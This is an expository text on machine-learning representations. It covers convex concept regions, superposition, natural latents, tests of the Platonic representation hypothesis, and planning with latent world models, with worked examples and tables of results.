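Gärdenfors's theory began with human concepts. A conceptual space has a dimension for each basic quality, such as size, weight or temperature. An object is a point in this space and a concept is a region. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions, where a region $S$ is convex if

$$x, y \in S \;\Rightarrow\; t x + (1-t) y \in S \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

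In words, everything on the straight line between two members is also a member.

Suppose we measure the objects on a table by width and height in centimetres. Let the typical cup be (8, 10) and the typical bowl (16, 6), and give every object the name of the nearer prototype. The boundary is the line $h = 2w - 16$, with cups above it and bowls below. Objects at (7, 6) and (11, 12) are both cups, and so is everything on the straight line between them, including the midpoint (9, 9). Both regions are convex, meaning that each contains every point between any two of its points, and they stay convex if we add more concepts with one prototype each. The category "narrower than 8 cm or wider than 16 cm" is not convex, because it contains widths of 6 and 18 cm but not 12 cm.

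Convexity matters to Gärdenfors because nobody meets the same object twice in exactly the same conditions, so a learner has to extend a concept beyond the cases it has seen. If the concept is convex, anything between two known examples also belongs to it. Learners also need few examples. In the cup and bowl example, the learner only has to estimate four numbers, which it can do by averaging a few cups and a few bowls, whereas a category of arbitrary shape could require examples along its whole boundary. Convex concepts combine well, since the overlap of "cup" and "red" is convex if both are. Convexity makes it easier to share a word, because two people who have seen different cups can still agree on most of the cases in between.

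Convexity alone does not make a concept natural. For example, the category "darker than mid-grey" is convex along the brightness dimension but is not natural. A region's shape also depends on the dimensions, so an encoder that twists the space, like the one in the discussion of identifiability, can bend a convex region into a spiral.

The convex account is compatible with the linear one but weaker. A threshold along one direction divides the space into two convex regions. A round region of cups surrounded by other objects is also convex, but no threshold along a single direction separates it from the rest.

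### Measuring convexity in trained networks

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch et al., 2023) introduces two scores to test whether trained networks arrange concepts this way. Both apply to decision regions, the sets of inputs that a network assigns to each class. For networks trained only on unlabelled data, the classes come from a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings.

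The Euclidean score is the share of points on the straight line between two embeddings of the same class that the network still assigns to that class, averaged over many pairs. The experimenters take both embeddings from the same layer, mark ten evenly spaced points between them, and run each point through the remaining layers.

Real inputs may occupy a curved surface in the embedding space, so a straight line between two cups may pass through points that match no possible photograph. The graph score allows for this by linking each data point to its ten nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. If the path runs through four other images and three of them are in the class, the score is 0.75. Two points with a direct link score 1, and two with no path between them score 0. The identifiability theorem leaves the rotation of the embedding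 space undetermined, but rotation changes neither the graph score nor the straight-line score.

Tětková and colleagues applied the scores to five kinds of data. The accuracies show how well each network classified its data with a frozen encoder and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples).

| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
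| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Movement from wrist sensors | ResNet-V2 | 4 activity levels | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 60% | about 69% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 85.3% | 93.5% |

Random labels would give a graph score of roughly one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1% for the photographs and 25% for the movement data. All measured scores were significantly higher. Convexity often rose from layer to layer. In the movement network, for example, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% after the first block of layers to 100% after the last. Fine-tuning generally raised both scores further.

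The 100% at the last layer is a mathematical certainty, as Tětková and colleagues prove. The final classifier gives class $k$ a score $a_k$ that is linear in the embedding, so

$$a_k\big(t x + (1-t) y\big) = t\,a_k(x) + (1-t)\,a_k(y).$$

If class $k$ has the highest score at both ends of a line, it has the highest score everywhere between them, even with an untrained encoder. The informative results are therefore the Euclidean scores at earlier layers and the graph scores, which stayed below 100% even at the last layer. A class may consist of several separate clusters, with other classes on the path between them.

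Gärdenfors's claim about easy learning suggests that a class with a more convex region before fine-tuning should be easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity in the pretrained network with its recall, the share of its members that the network recognised after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.24 ± 0.06 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 ± 0.06 for the graph score. They call this a strong association, but it accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall between classes. The comparison also covers all five kinds of data, whose scores are not directly comparable. A class of very similar images could also be both more convex and easier to recognise without convexity itself helping.

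The study later appeared in *Nature Communications*. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an announcement from the Technical University of Denmark, suggests that training might be designed to encourage convex regions if convexity proves a reliable predictor. Training models this way would test whether convexity causes better learning. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) also found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human judgements.

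### More concepts than dimensions

An outdoor scene may involve far more concepts than an embedding has numbers. Under superposition, an encoder gives every concept a direction anyway, and the directions overlap. If $c$ lists the strengths of $m$ concepts and the embedding $z$ has only $d$ numbers, then

$$z = W c, \qquad d < m,$$

where each column of the matrix $W$ is one concept's direction. Infinitely many lists $c$ give the same $z$. The arrangement can still work if $c$ is sparse, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one frame.

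For example, a two-dimensional embedding can hold three concepts 120 degrees apart, with cup at (1, 0), knife at (−0.5, 0.87) and sponge at (−0.5, −0.87). Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and no frame shows more than two of them. Each pair of objects then falls in its own third of the plane, so we can identify the pair and solve for the two strengths. The embedding loses no information, but decoding it requires a nonlinear step.

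Now train a linear probe to detect a cup stronger than 0.5, using frames that show a cup with a knife or a knife with a sponge. The boundary

$$z_1 + 0.58\,z_2 = 0.5$$

classifies all these frames correctly, and no other straight line does. With a cup and a knife, the left side equals the cup's strength. With a cup and a sponge, a pair absent from training, it equals the cup's strength minus the sponge's. A cup of strength 0.9 beside a sponge of strength 0.6 scores 0.3, and the probe misses it.

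The concept is not convex here either. A cup of strength 0.6 with a knife of strength 1 has the embedding (0.1, 0.87), and the same cup with a sponge of strength 1 has (0.1, −0.87). Their midpoint, (0.1, 0), falls outside the concept because it represents a cup of strength only 0.1 with nothing beside it. So a concept can have its own direction without occupying a convex region, and a linear probe for it can fail.

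### Reading, changing and recombining

Evidence about any of these arrangements comes in three grades.

| Evidence | Test for the concept "cup" | What a success leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-out | A probe detects cups from the frozen embedding | The network may not use this information |
| Change | Adding the cup direction to the embedding changes the output to match | It may work only in familiar combinations |
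| Recombination | Both tests still succeed with a cup beside a sponge, a pair absent from training | Other new combinations may fail |

Much of the evidence for linear concepts comes from reading them out of embeddings. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear representations of place and time in language models, and a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones across topics. Other evidence comes from changing a model's representations, as in the steering example that turns "king" into "queen" and the edits to the Othello network, some of which used boards outside the training distribution. Computing the Euclidean convexity score also involves altering embeddings, but this only tests whether the answer stays the same. Robustness to new scenes depends on recombining concepts, for which there is the least evidence.

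Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested recombination directly in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They distinguish linearly represented concepts, as in $z = Wc$, from linearly accessible ones, which a linear probe can recover. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, they estimate that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model.

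They generated artificial embeddings from known sparse concepts and withheld certain combinations from training. One of the methods they compared was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of concept directions together with an encoder that estimates the active concepts in one pass. Another was sparse coding, which searches separately for each embedding's concepts by solving

$$\min_c\ \tfrac12 \lVert z - W c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 ,$$

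where $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths and $\lambda$ sets the preference for few active concepts.

Given the true dictionary, sparse coding classified withheld combinations with about 97% accuracy with 50 to 10,000 concepts, showing that the embeddings contained the needed information. When sparse coding had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe, but fell behind the probe at larger scales. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any scale, and more training data did not close their gap to sparse coding. Replacing their encoder with sparse coding did not help much, because the directions in their dictionaries were substantially wrong.

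These failures occurred on synthetic data. On eight text-classification tasks with embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for sparse autoencoders. Those tests withheld no combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. They also argue that earlier work, which found linear probes better than sparse autoencoders on new data, shows a weakness of the autoencoders and doesn't establish that linear decoding is sufficient. The objection to probes also depends on superposition. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, and $W$ keeps them distinct, a linear boundary between concepts stays linear in the embedding. These conditions could hold for a simple table scene, but few people would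 expect them to hold for a street scene.

### Correct outputs from disordered networks

Good outputs don't guarantee a good arrangement either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, each taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. For the other, Kumar and colleagues trained a network of equivalent design from random weights, using gradient descent to copy the finished skull, and it matched the picture almost perfectly.

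Because the input has so few dimensions, each unit's activity can be shown as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The copy showed a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opened the mouth, while changing single weights in the copy distorted the skull.

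Kumar and colleagues call the copy's arrangement a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms (fractured), and features that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They report that the units contain fine patterns unrelated to a skull, and that the disorder remains when they view the activity in another basis or change the weights in random directions. They take this as evidence against the possibility that the copy contains tidy features in a rotated form, as a LeJEPA embedding can.

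A network that has to draw one picture is very different from an encoder trained on millions of videos. In their position paper, Kumar and colleagues support the wider claim with examples such as one from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but suggest that the underlying fracture may remain. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

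Later work complicates the contrast between breeding and training. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models instead of people choosing the images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than a trained copy, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes.

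The practical question is whether a tidy arrangement helps when something changes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, two of whose earlier papers include the one on the skull, tested this with the function $y = |x|$. A hand-built network can represent it as

$$y = k\,\big(\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big),$$

so that changing $k$ alters the slope on both sides at once. They trained such networks, and ordinary ones that had learned the function from data, on positive $x$ only, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. After many repetitions, the hand-built networks had kept the function for negative $x$ substantially better. The same pattern held for networks that draw images.

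The advantage depends on how the data change. New data can destroy the tidy arrangement if they break the symmetry or if their slope is too far from the old one, even though the network could represent the new slope by changing $k$ alone. The data also don't determine which regularity is the right one. Between −1 and 1, $|x|$ is identical to one period of a triangle wave, and a network built around the wave would be just as tidy but would give different answers for $x$ beyond 1.

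## Whether models and people arrive at the same concepts

Separate learners could form different concepts, just as two networks can fit the same data but generalize differently. But if natural concepts follow the structure of the world, learners with different designs and training data should mostly find the same ones. This matters when a person asks a robot for a cup, because the robot has to use its embedding to identify the objects the person means.

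### Natural latents

John Wentworth calls the general claim the natural abstraction hypothesis. He defines an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room seldom needs to know more than its temperature. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are short summaries like this, and that a wide range of learners converge on roughly the same ones.

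Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept carries over from one learner to another. They split the observations into parts, say $X_1$ and $X_2$, and call a hidden variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it satisfies

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{(mediation)},$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{(redundancy)}.$$

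Mediation means that the parts become independent once we know $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it 200 times. Many heads in the first 100 flips make many heads in the last 100 more likely, but once we know the kind of coin, the first 100 flips don't help us predict the last 100. Either batch is also enough to identify the kind, because guessing from the majority of 100 flips is wrong less than once in 40,000 trials. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, up to a tiny error. If every flip counts as a separate part, redundancy has to take a weaker form, since one flip is weak evidence of the kind. We can leave out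 any single flip and still work out the kind from the other 199. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large batches because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

Their central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of $\Lambda$ allows just one value of $\Lambda'$.

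Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches but explain them differently. Alice uses the kind of coin. Bob may use something more elaborate, such as the kind of coin plus the date of manufacture, as long as it satisfies mediation. The theorem implies that Bob's variable determines Alice's, so her concept can be translated into his terms. If both use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

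Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either batch, $X_1$ or $X_2$, as his variable, because each trivially accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so each batch alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

### Where the guarantee stops

Exact natural latents are rare, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting ones to be approximate. If a coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, the bias satisfies mediation, but no finite batch of flips determines it exactly. Whether heads outnumber tails comes much closer to satisfying redundancy. In their calculation with two batches of 1,000 flips, knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. But the majority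 fails mediation badly, because among coins that favour heads, the shares of heads in the two batches still have a correlation of about 0.99. Rounding the bias to finer steps improves mediation but weakens redundancy, so whether the bias counts as natural depends on how much error one accepts.

Training can recover a factor even when no exact natural latent exists. In the drifting Gaussian world where LeJEPA provably recovers the factors, consecutive block positions are related, but any position can follow any other, so no informative summary of one position is certain to match a summary of the next.

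The conditions don't select for importance either. Wentworth and Lorell expect anything that stays constant over a long period to be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. In the tabletop example, this includes the block's shape, but also a lamp's brightness if it never changes. The slow-feature objection to latent prediction therefore applies here too.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts. Two encoders of limited size may not make the same predictions, for instance if only one records the ball. The function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's can also be arbitrarily complicated. A raw video frame determines the block's position just as a tidy embedding does, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe could find Alice's concept in Bob's network.

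Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that learners will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, which suits a learner that must tolerate faults in individual inputs. Whether trained networks use natural latents is an empirical question.

### Comparing neighbours

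Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjectured that networks trained separately on images and on text converge to similar representations of the world behind both. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues reported that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike.

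The two kinds of model produce embeddings of different lengths, so nobody can compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues instead took pairs of images and captions and compared each item's neighbours. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A's embedding space, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\right|}{k}.$$

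Take four objects, one-number embeddings and $k = 1$.

| Object | Image embedding | Nearest | Caption embedding | Nearest | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | 0 | Bowl | 0 | Bowl | Yes |
| Bowl | 1 | Cup | 10 | Cup | Yes |
| Sponge | 3 | Bowl | 25 | Knife | No |
| Knife | 7 | Sponge | 30 | Sponge | Yes |

The score is 3/4. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 1/3 here. The score doesn't depend on how far apart the neighbours are. The cup and bowl are much closer together than the knife and sponge in the image space, and farther apart than the knife and sponge in the caption space, but both pairs count as matches.

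Using $k = 10$ and 1,024 pairs, Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pairs and found a much weaker trend. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the same in both models because there is only one other car. Koepke and colleagues give an example from a large collection, where the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

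Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining agreement reflects broad categories rather than fine detail. This limits the original finding but does not make the agreement spurious. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 and 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement.

They also report that the trend does not hold for newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disputes this, finding that it does hold if the captions are clean and informative enough. Even then, an image model and a language model agree much less with each other than two models of the same kind do.

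### Agreement that chance can produce

The most damaging criticism is that larger networks can score higher on the measures even when their embeddings are unrelated, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows.

One cause is width, the number of values in an embedding. It strongly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. If two models assign independent random embeddings of width $d$ to $n$ items, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 items, these unrelated embeddings have a CKA of 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at 4,096. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score does not depend on width and is only about 0.01 in Huh and colleagues' test.

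The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer and a 32-layer network give 768 pairs of layers to choose from, so deeper networks tend to score higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and find the score $c$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. A real score $T$ then becomes

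$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55, for example, shrinks to 0.11.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and afterwards they found no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

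You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They join all the items in each space into the tree with the shortest total length, then count the links that the two trees share. This measure covers the structure of the whole collection but still ignores distances. The agreement survived the shuffling correction and generally grew with model capacity. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, both the agreement and the trend weakened, more so as the requirement became stricter. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise observe that the evidence for the original hypothesis shows only a weak form of agreement, while the hypothesis itself is about a strong form.

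The missing agreement on distances matters for control, because two models with the same neighbours can still lead a planner to different plans.

In theory, models can agree fully under strict conditions. If two encoders each recover the same factors up to a rotation, their embeddings differ only by a rotation, so all distances between embeddings match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models trained separately on different kinds of data. The proof assumes that both kinds of data show the same world and that the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models, which predict the next word, are not trained on such pairs. The paper reports that its 109-million-parameter text encoder aligned better with vision than language models 660 times larger, which suggests that the training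 objective can matter more than size.

### World models of one environment

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes world models more alike. The team trained predictors of the same design on four different frozen image encoders. Three were vision transformers: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and MAE, trained by masked reconstruction. The fourth was ResNet, an older convolutional design. The tasks were two kinds of navigation, pushing the T-shaped block, and handling a rope and loose particles.

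The nearest-neighbour score measured how similar each predictor's internal activations were to those of a reference model based on DINOv2. During training, the SigLIP and MAE models became more similar to the reference on most tasks, while the ResNet model stayed near its low starting level. The predictors did not just copy similarities between the encoders. After one pass through the data, similarity between predictors was usually lower than similarity between their encoders, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. Over longer training it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

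A model could plan successfully without this convergence. In the PointMaze task, the ResNet model succeeded in 76% of trials, while three larger DINOv2 models that were much closer to the reference succeeded in 72 to 74%. The convergence of the other models is also less surprising because all the predictors had the same design and learned from the same environments.

Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained networks to translate between them. The table gives the success rates of the combined models.

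| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On Wall, the harder of the two tasks, the intact models had success rates of 0.90 with DINOv2, 0.86 with SigLIP and 0.56 with MAE. Li and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to MAE's weaker planning. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's layers worked much better as the second half of a combined model than as the first, and the intact MAE model succeeded in more than half its trials. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the translating networks were trained too and may have supplied part of what the two halves lacked.

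### Many tasks, one map

Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work. Park tested this idea with the networks that answered geometric questions about cities. Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently, even though each answered its own questions accurately.

Park next compared pairs of networks that were each trained on two or three kinds of question, with no kind in common. Their average CKA was much higher, levelling off at about 0.85 in the later layers. This is good evidence that training on varied tasks pushes networks towards the same representation, at least when the networks share a design and learn about the same cities.

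Only the questions about distance kept networks from placing the invented Atlantic cities on this map. When further training included these questions, a linear probe's errors in locating the new cities were nearly ten times as large. Two networks can therefore agree about the existing cities and still differ in how well they add new ones.

### Odd-one-out judgements and typical members

Psychologists can measure people's concepts by showing them three objects, say a cup, a bowl and a knife, and asking which is the odd one out. A person who picks the knife has judged the cup and bowl to be the most similar pair. A model can take the same test. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the embeddings of objects $i$ and $j$, a common rule gives object $k$ the probability

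$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

If the similarity is 2 for the cup and bowl and 0.5 for the other two pairs, the model picks the knife with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The choice of objects determines which level of a concept the test measures. Choosing among three breeds of dog requires fine distinctions, while choosing among a dog, a fish and a lorry requires only the broad category of animals.

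In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models do not capture all these levels of abstraction as people do. To correct this, they trained a teacher model to imitate human odd-one-out judgements, then used its judgements to fine-tune existing vision models. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people, including on a new set of human judgements at several levels of abstraction. They also generalised better on a range of machine-learning tasks and were more robust to distribution shift.

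The gain under distribution shift supports the idea that a human-like arrangement of concepts is useful. But the models needed human judgements to acquire that arrangement, which counts against the stronger claim that capable learners find human concepts on their own. The method also relies on the teacher to extend a limited set of human judgements to new images, so any errors the teacher makes in imitating people pass to the other models.

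Language models show a similar gap. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' word embeddings with data from classic psychology experiments in which people sorted items into categories and rated how typical each one was. The models broadly reproduced the categories, such as birds or furniture, but matched the typicality ratings poorly. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the distances between embeddings did not reliably reflect such differences. Shani and colleagues suggest that language models compress information more aggressively than people do, losing distinctions within a category.

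These two results are compatible, because the boundary between categories does not determine their typical members. Suppose one learner's typical cup is 8 cm wide and its typical bowl 16 cm, while another's are 10 and 14 cm. If each learner names an object after the nearer prototype, both put the boundary at 12 cm and agree on every name, but they still disagree about which cup is the most typical. Comparing only the category names they give can't reveal this difference, though it may affect how each learner extends the concept to an unusual cup.

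### Shared data and shared errors

Even close agreement can come from something other than the structure of the world. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to similar training data, scale and objectives. People choose what to photograph and write about. They tend to photograph cups upright on tables and mention them alongside coffee, so an image model and a language model can both place cups near coffee pots. Language models also learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories, so they may reproduce human categories without discovering them independently.

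*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose one unit in each of two networks responds to both the block and its shadow. The units' responses may correlate perfectly, but the correlation can't show whether they represent "block" or "block or shadow". The paper suggests analysing how a system uses a representation in a task. In this example, one could check whether the arm tries to push the shadow.

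Agreement between models is also a poor guide to accuracy unless they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and 99% of those shared answers are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 90% of their answers are right. The second pair looks more convergent, but checking one model against the other reveals no errors. Models with similar weaknesses can also fail under the same attack, since an adversarial perturbation designed for one model often works on another.

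## Planning with learned world models when the scene changes

The distances a planner relies on can differ between models and can also change within a single model. If fresh paint on the table shifts the embeddings, the planner may choose a different push even though the block and the goal have not moved.

### One planning cycle

With $o_1$ for the current frame and $o_g$ for the goal picture, the cost of a sequence of $H$ actions is the squared distance between its last predicted embedding and the goal's:

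$$\hat z_1 = E(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad C(a_{1:H}) = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - E(o_g) \rVert^2 .$$

There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so many planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sequences at random and narrows the sampling each round. CEM stores the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each action in the plan. In each round, it draws a batch of sequences from these distributions, scores them and keeps the best few, called the elites. It then resets the means and standard deviations to those of the elites.

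For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, the block's position, and each action adds its value to that number. The block is at 0 and the goal is at 2. The plan has two actions, both with an initial mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner scores six sequences, including the current mean, and keeps three.

| Sequence | First action | Second action | Predicted end | Cost | Kept |
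| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | No |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.16 | Yes |
| C | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.56 | No |
| D | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.04 | Yes |
| E | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 7.84 | No |
| F | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.81 | Yes |

The elites have mean actions of 1.2 and 0.9, with standard deviations of about 0.33 and 0.37. Taking these mean actions would move the block to 2.1, where the cost function equals 0.01. The next round samples more narrowly around them. After the last round, CEM returns the final mean.

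In their platform study, Maes and colleagues drew 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept 30 per round. Each sequence covered five predictor steps, so a single plan used the predictor 45,000 times. Each predictor step represented five simulator steps.

Errors accumulate when the predictor runs on its own outputs, so a planner can limit them by carrying out only the first few actions of each plan before it takes a new frame and plans again. The platform study instead carried out all 25 simulator steps of each plan and allowed 50 steps per episode, so the planner could make at most two plans.

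### Results in familiar scenes

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both plan in this way. DINO-WM's frozen encoder produces a vector for each image patch, whereas LeWorldModel compresses each frame into one vector of 192 numbers. LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters. Maes and colleagues report that it trains on a single GPU in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders.

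The platform study used 50 episodes per task to compare these models with PLDM and an imitation policy, which copies recorded actions without planning. In Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube.

| Method | Success on PushT | Success on Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation policy | 75% | 84% |

The difference between 94% and 92% is one episode. On Cube, the imitation policy beat two of the three world models, so planning does not always beat imitation in a familiar scene.

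The usual success criterion for Cube is also lenient. It checks only the cube's position, and the goal image comes from just 25 steps later. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, found that a robot that did nothing therefore succeeded in 42.7% of episodes. Requiring the gripper to reach its goal position as well cut this to 2.7%.

DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel originally planned only in simulation. Fu and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds an action-conditioned predictor to a frozen encoder pretrained on video, has planned on physical robots.

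Their own model, LeWAM, tackles a weakness of CEM. A 25-step plan for PushT consists of 50 numbers, but a plan for Transport, a task with two robot arms, consists of 350. Random sampling is much less likely to find a good plan among that many. LeWAM therefore learns to propose actions. During training, the program mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + sA, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

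and the network learns to output $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real actions. At test time, it starts from pure noise and follows the learned direction in eight small steps to a plausible sequence. Its predictor imagines the result, the network proposes further actions from there, and so on to the end of the plan. The planner then improves all the proposals by gradient descent on the cost $C$, with a small penalty for moving far from the original proposal, and picks the best.

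LeWAM trains the encoder, the predictor and the action proposals together, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded in 93.5% of episodes on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with CEM. On Transport, LeWAM succeeded in 83.3% of episodes, while LeWorldModel succeeded in 2.8%, which was no better than taking random actions.

The table shows success rates as Fu and colleagues moved the goal further into the future. Each cell gives LeWAM's rate, then LeWorldModel's.

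| Task | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 94.7% / 68.7% | 60.7% / 12.0% | 43.3% / 2.7% |
| Cube | 100% / 100% | 88.0% / 0% | 82.0% / 4.0% |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window and buttons) | 82.7% / 44.7% | 73.3% / 31.3% | 56.0% / 36.0% |
| Puzzle (buttons to press in order) | 74.0% / 10.0% | 14.0% / 4.7% | 3.3% / 0.7% |

LeWorldModel's score on Cube fell from perfect to zero when the goal moved from 25 to 50 steps away, even though the scenes looked the same. This may be because the arm only has to approach the cube for the nearest goals but has to move it for more distant ones. LeWAM did much better, except on Puzzle.

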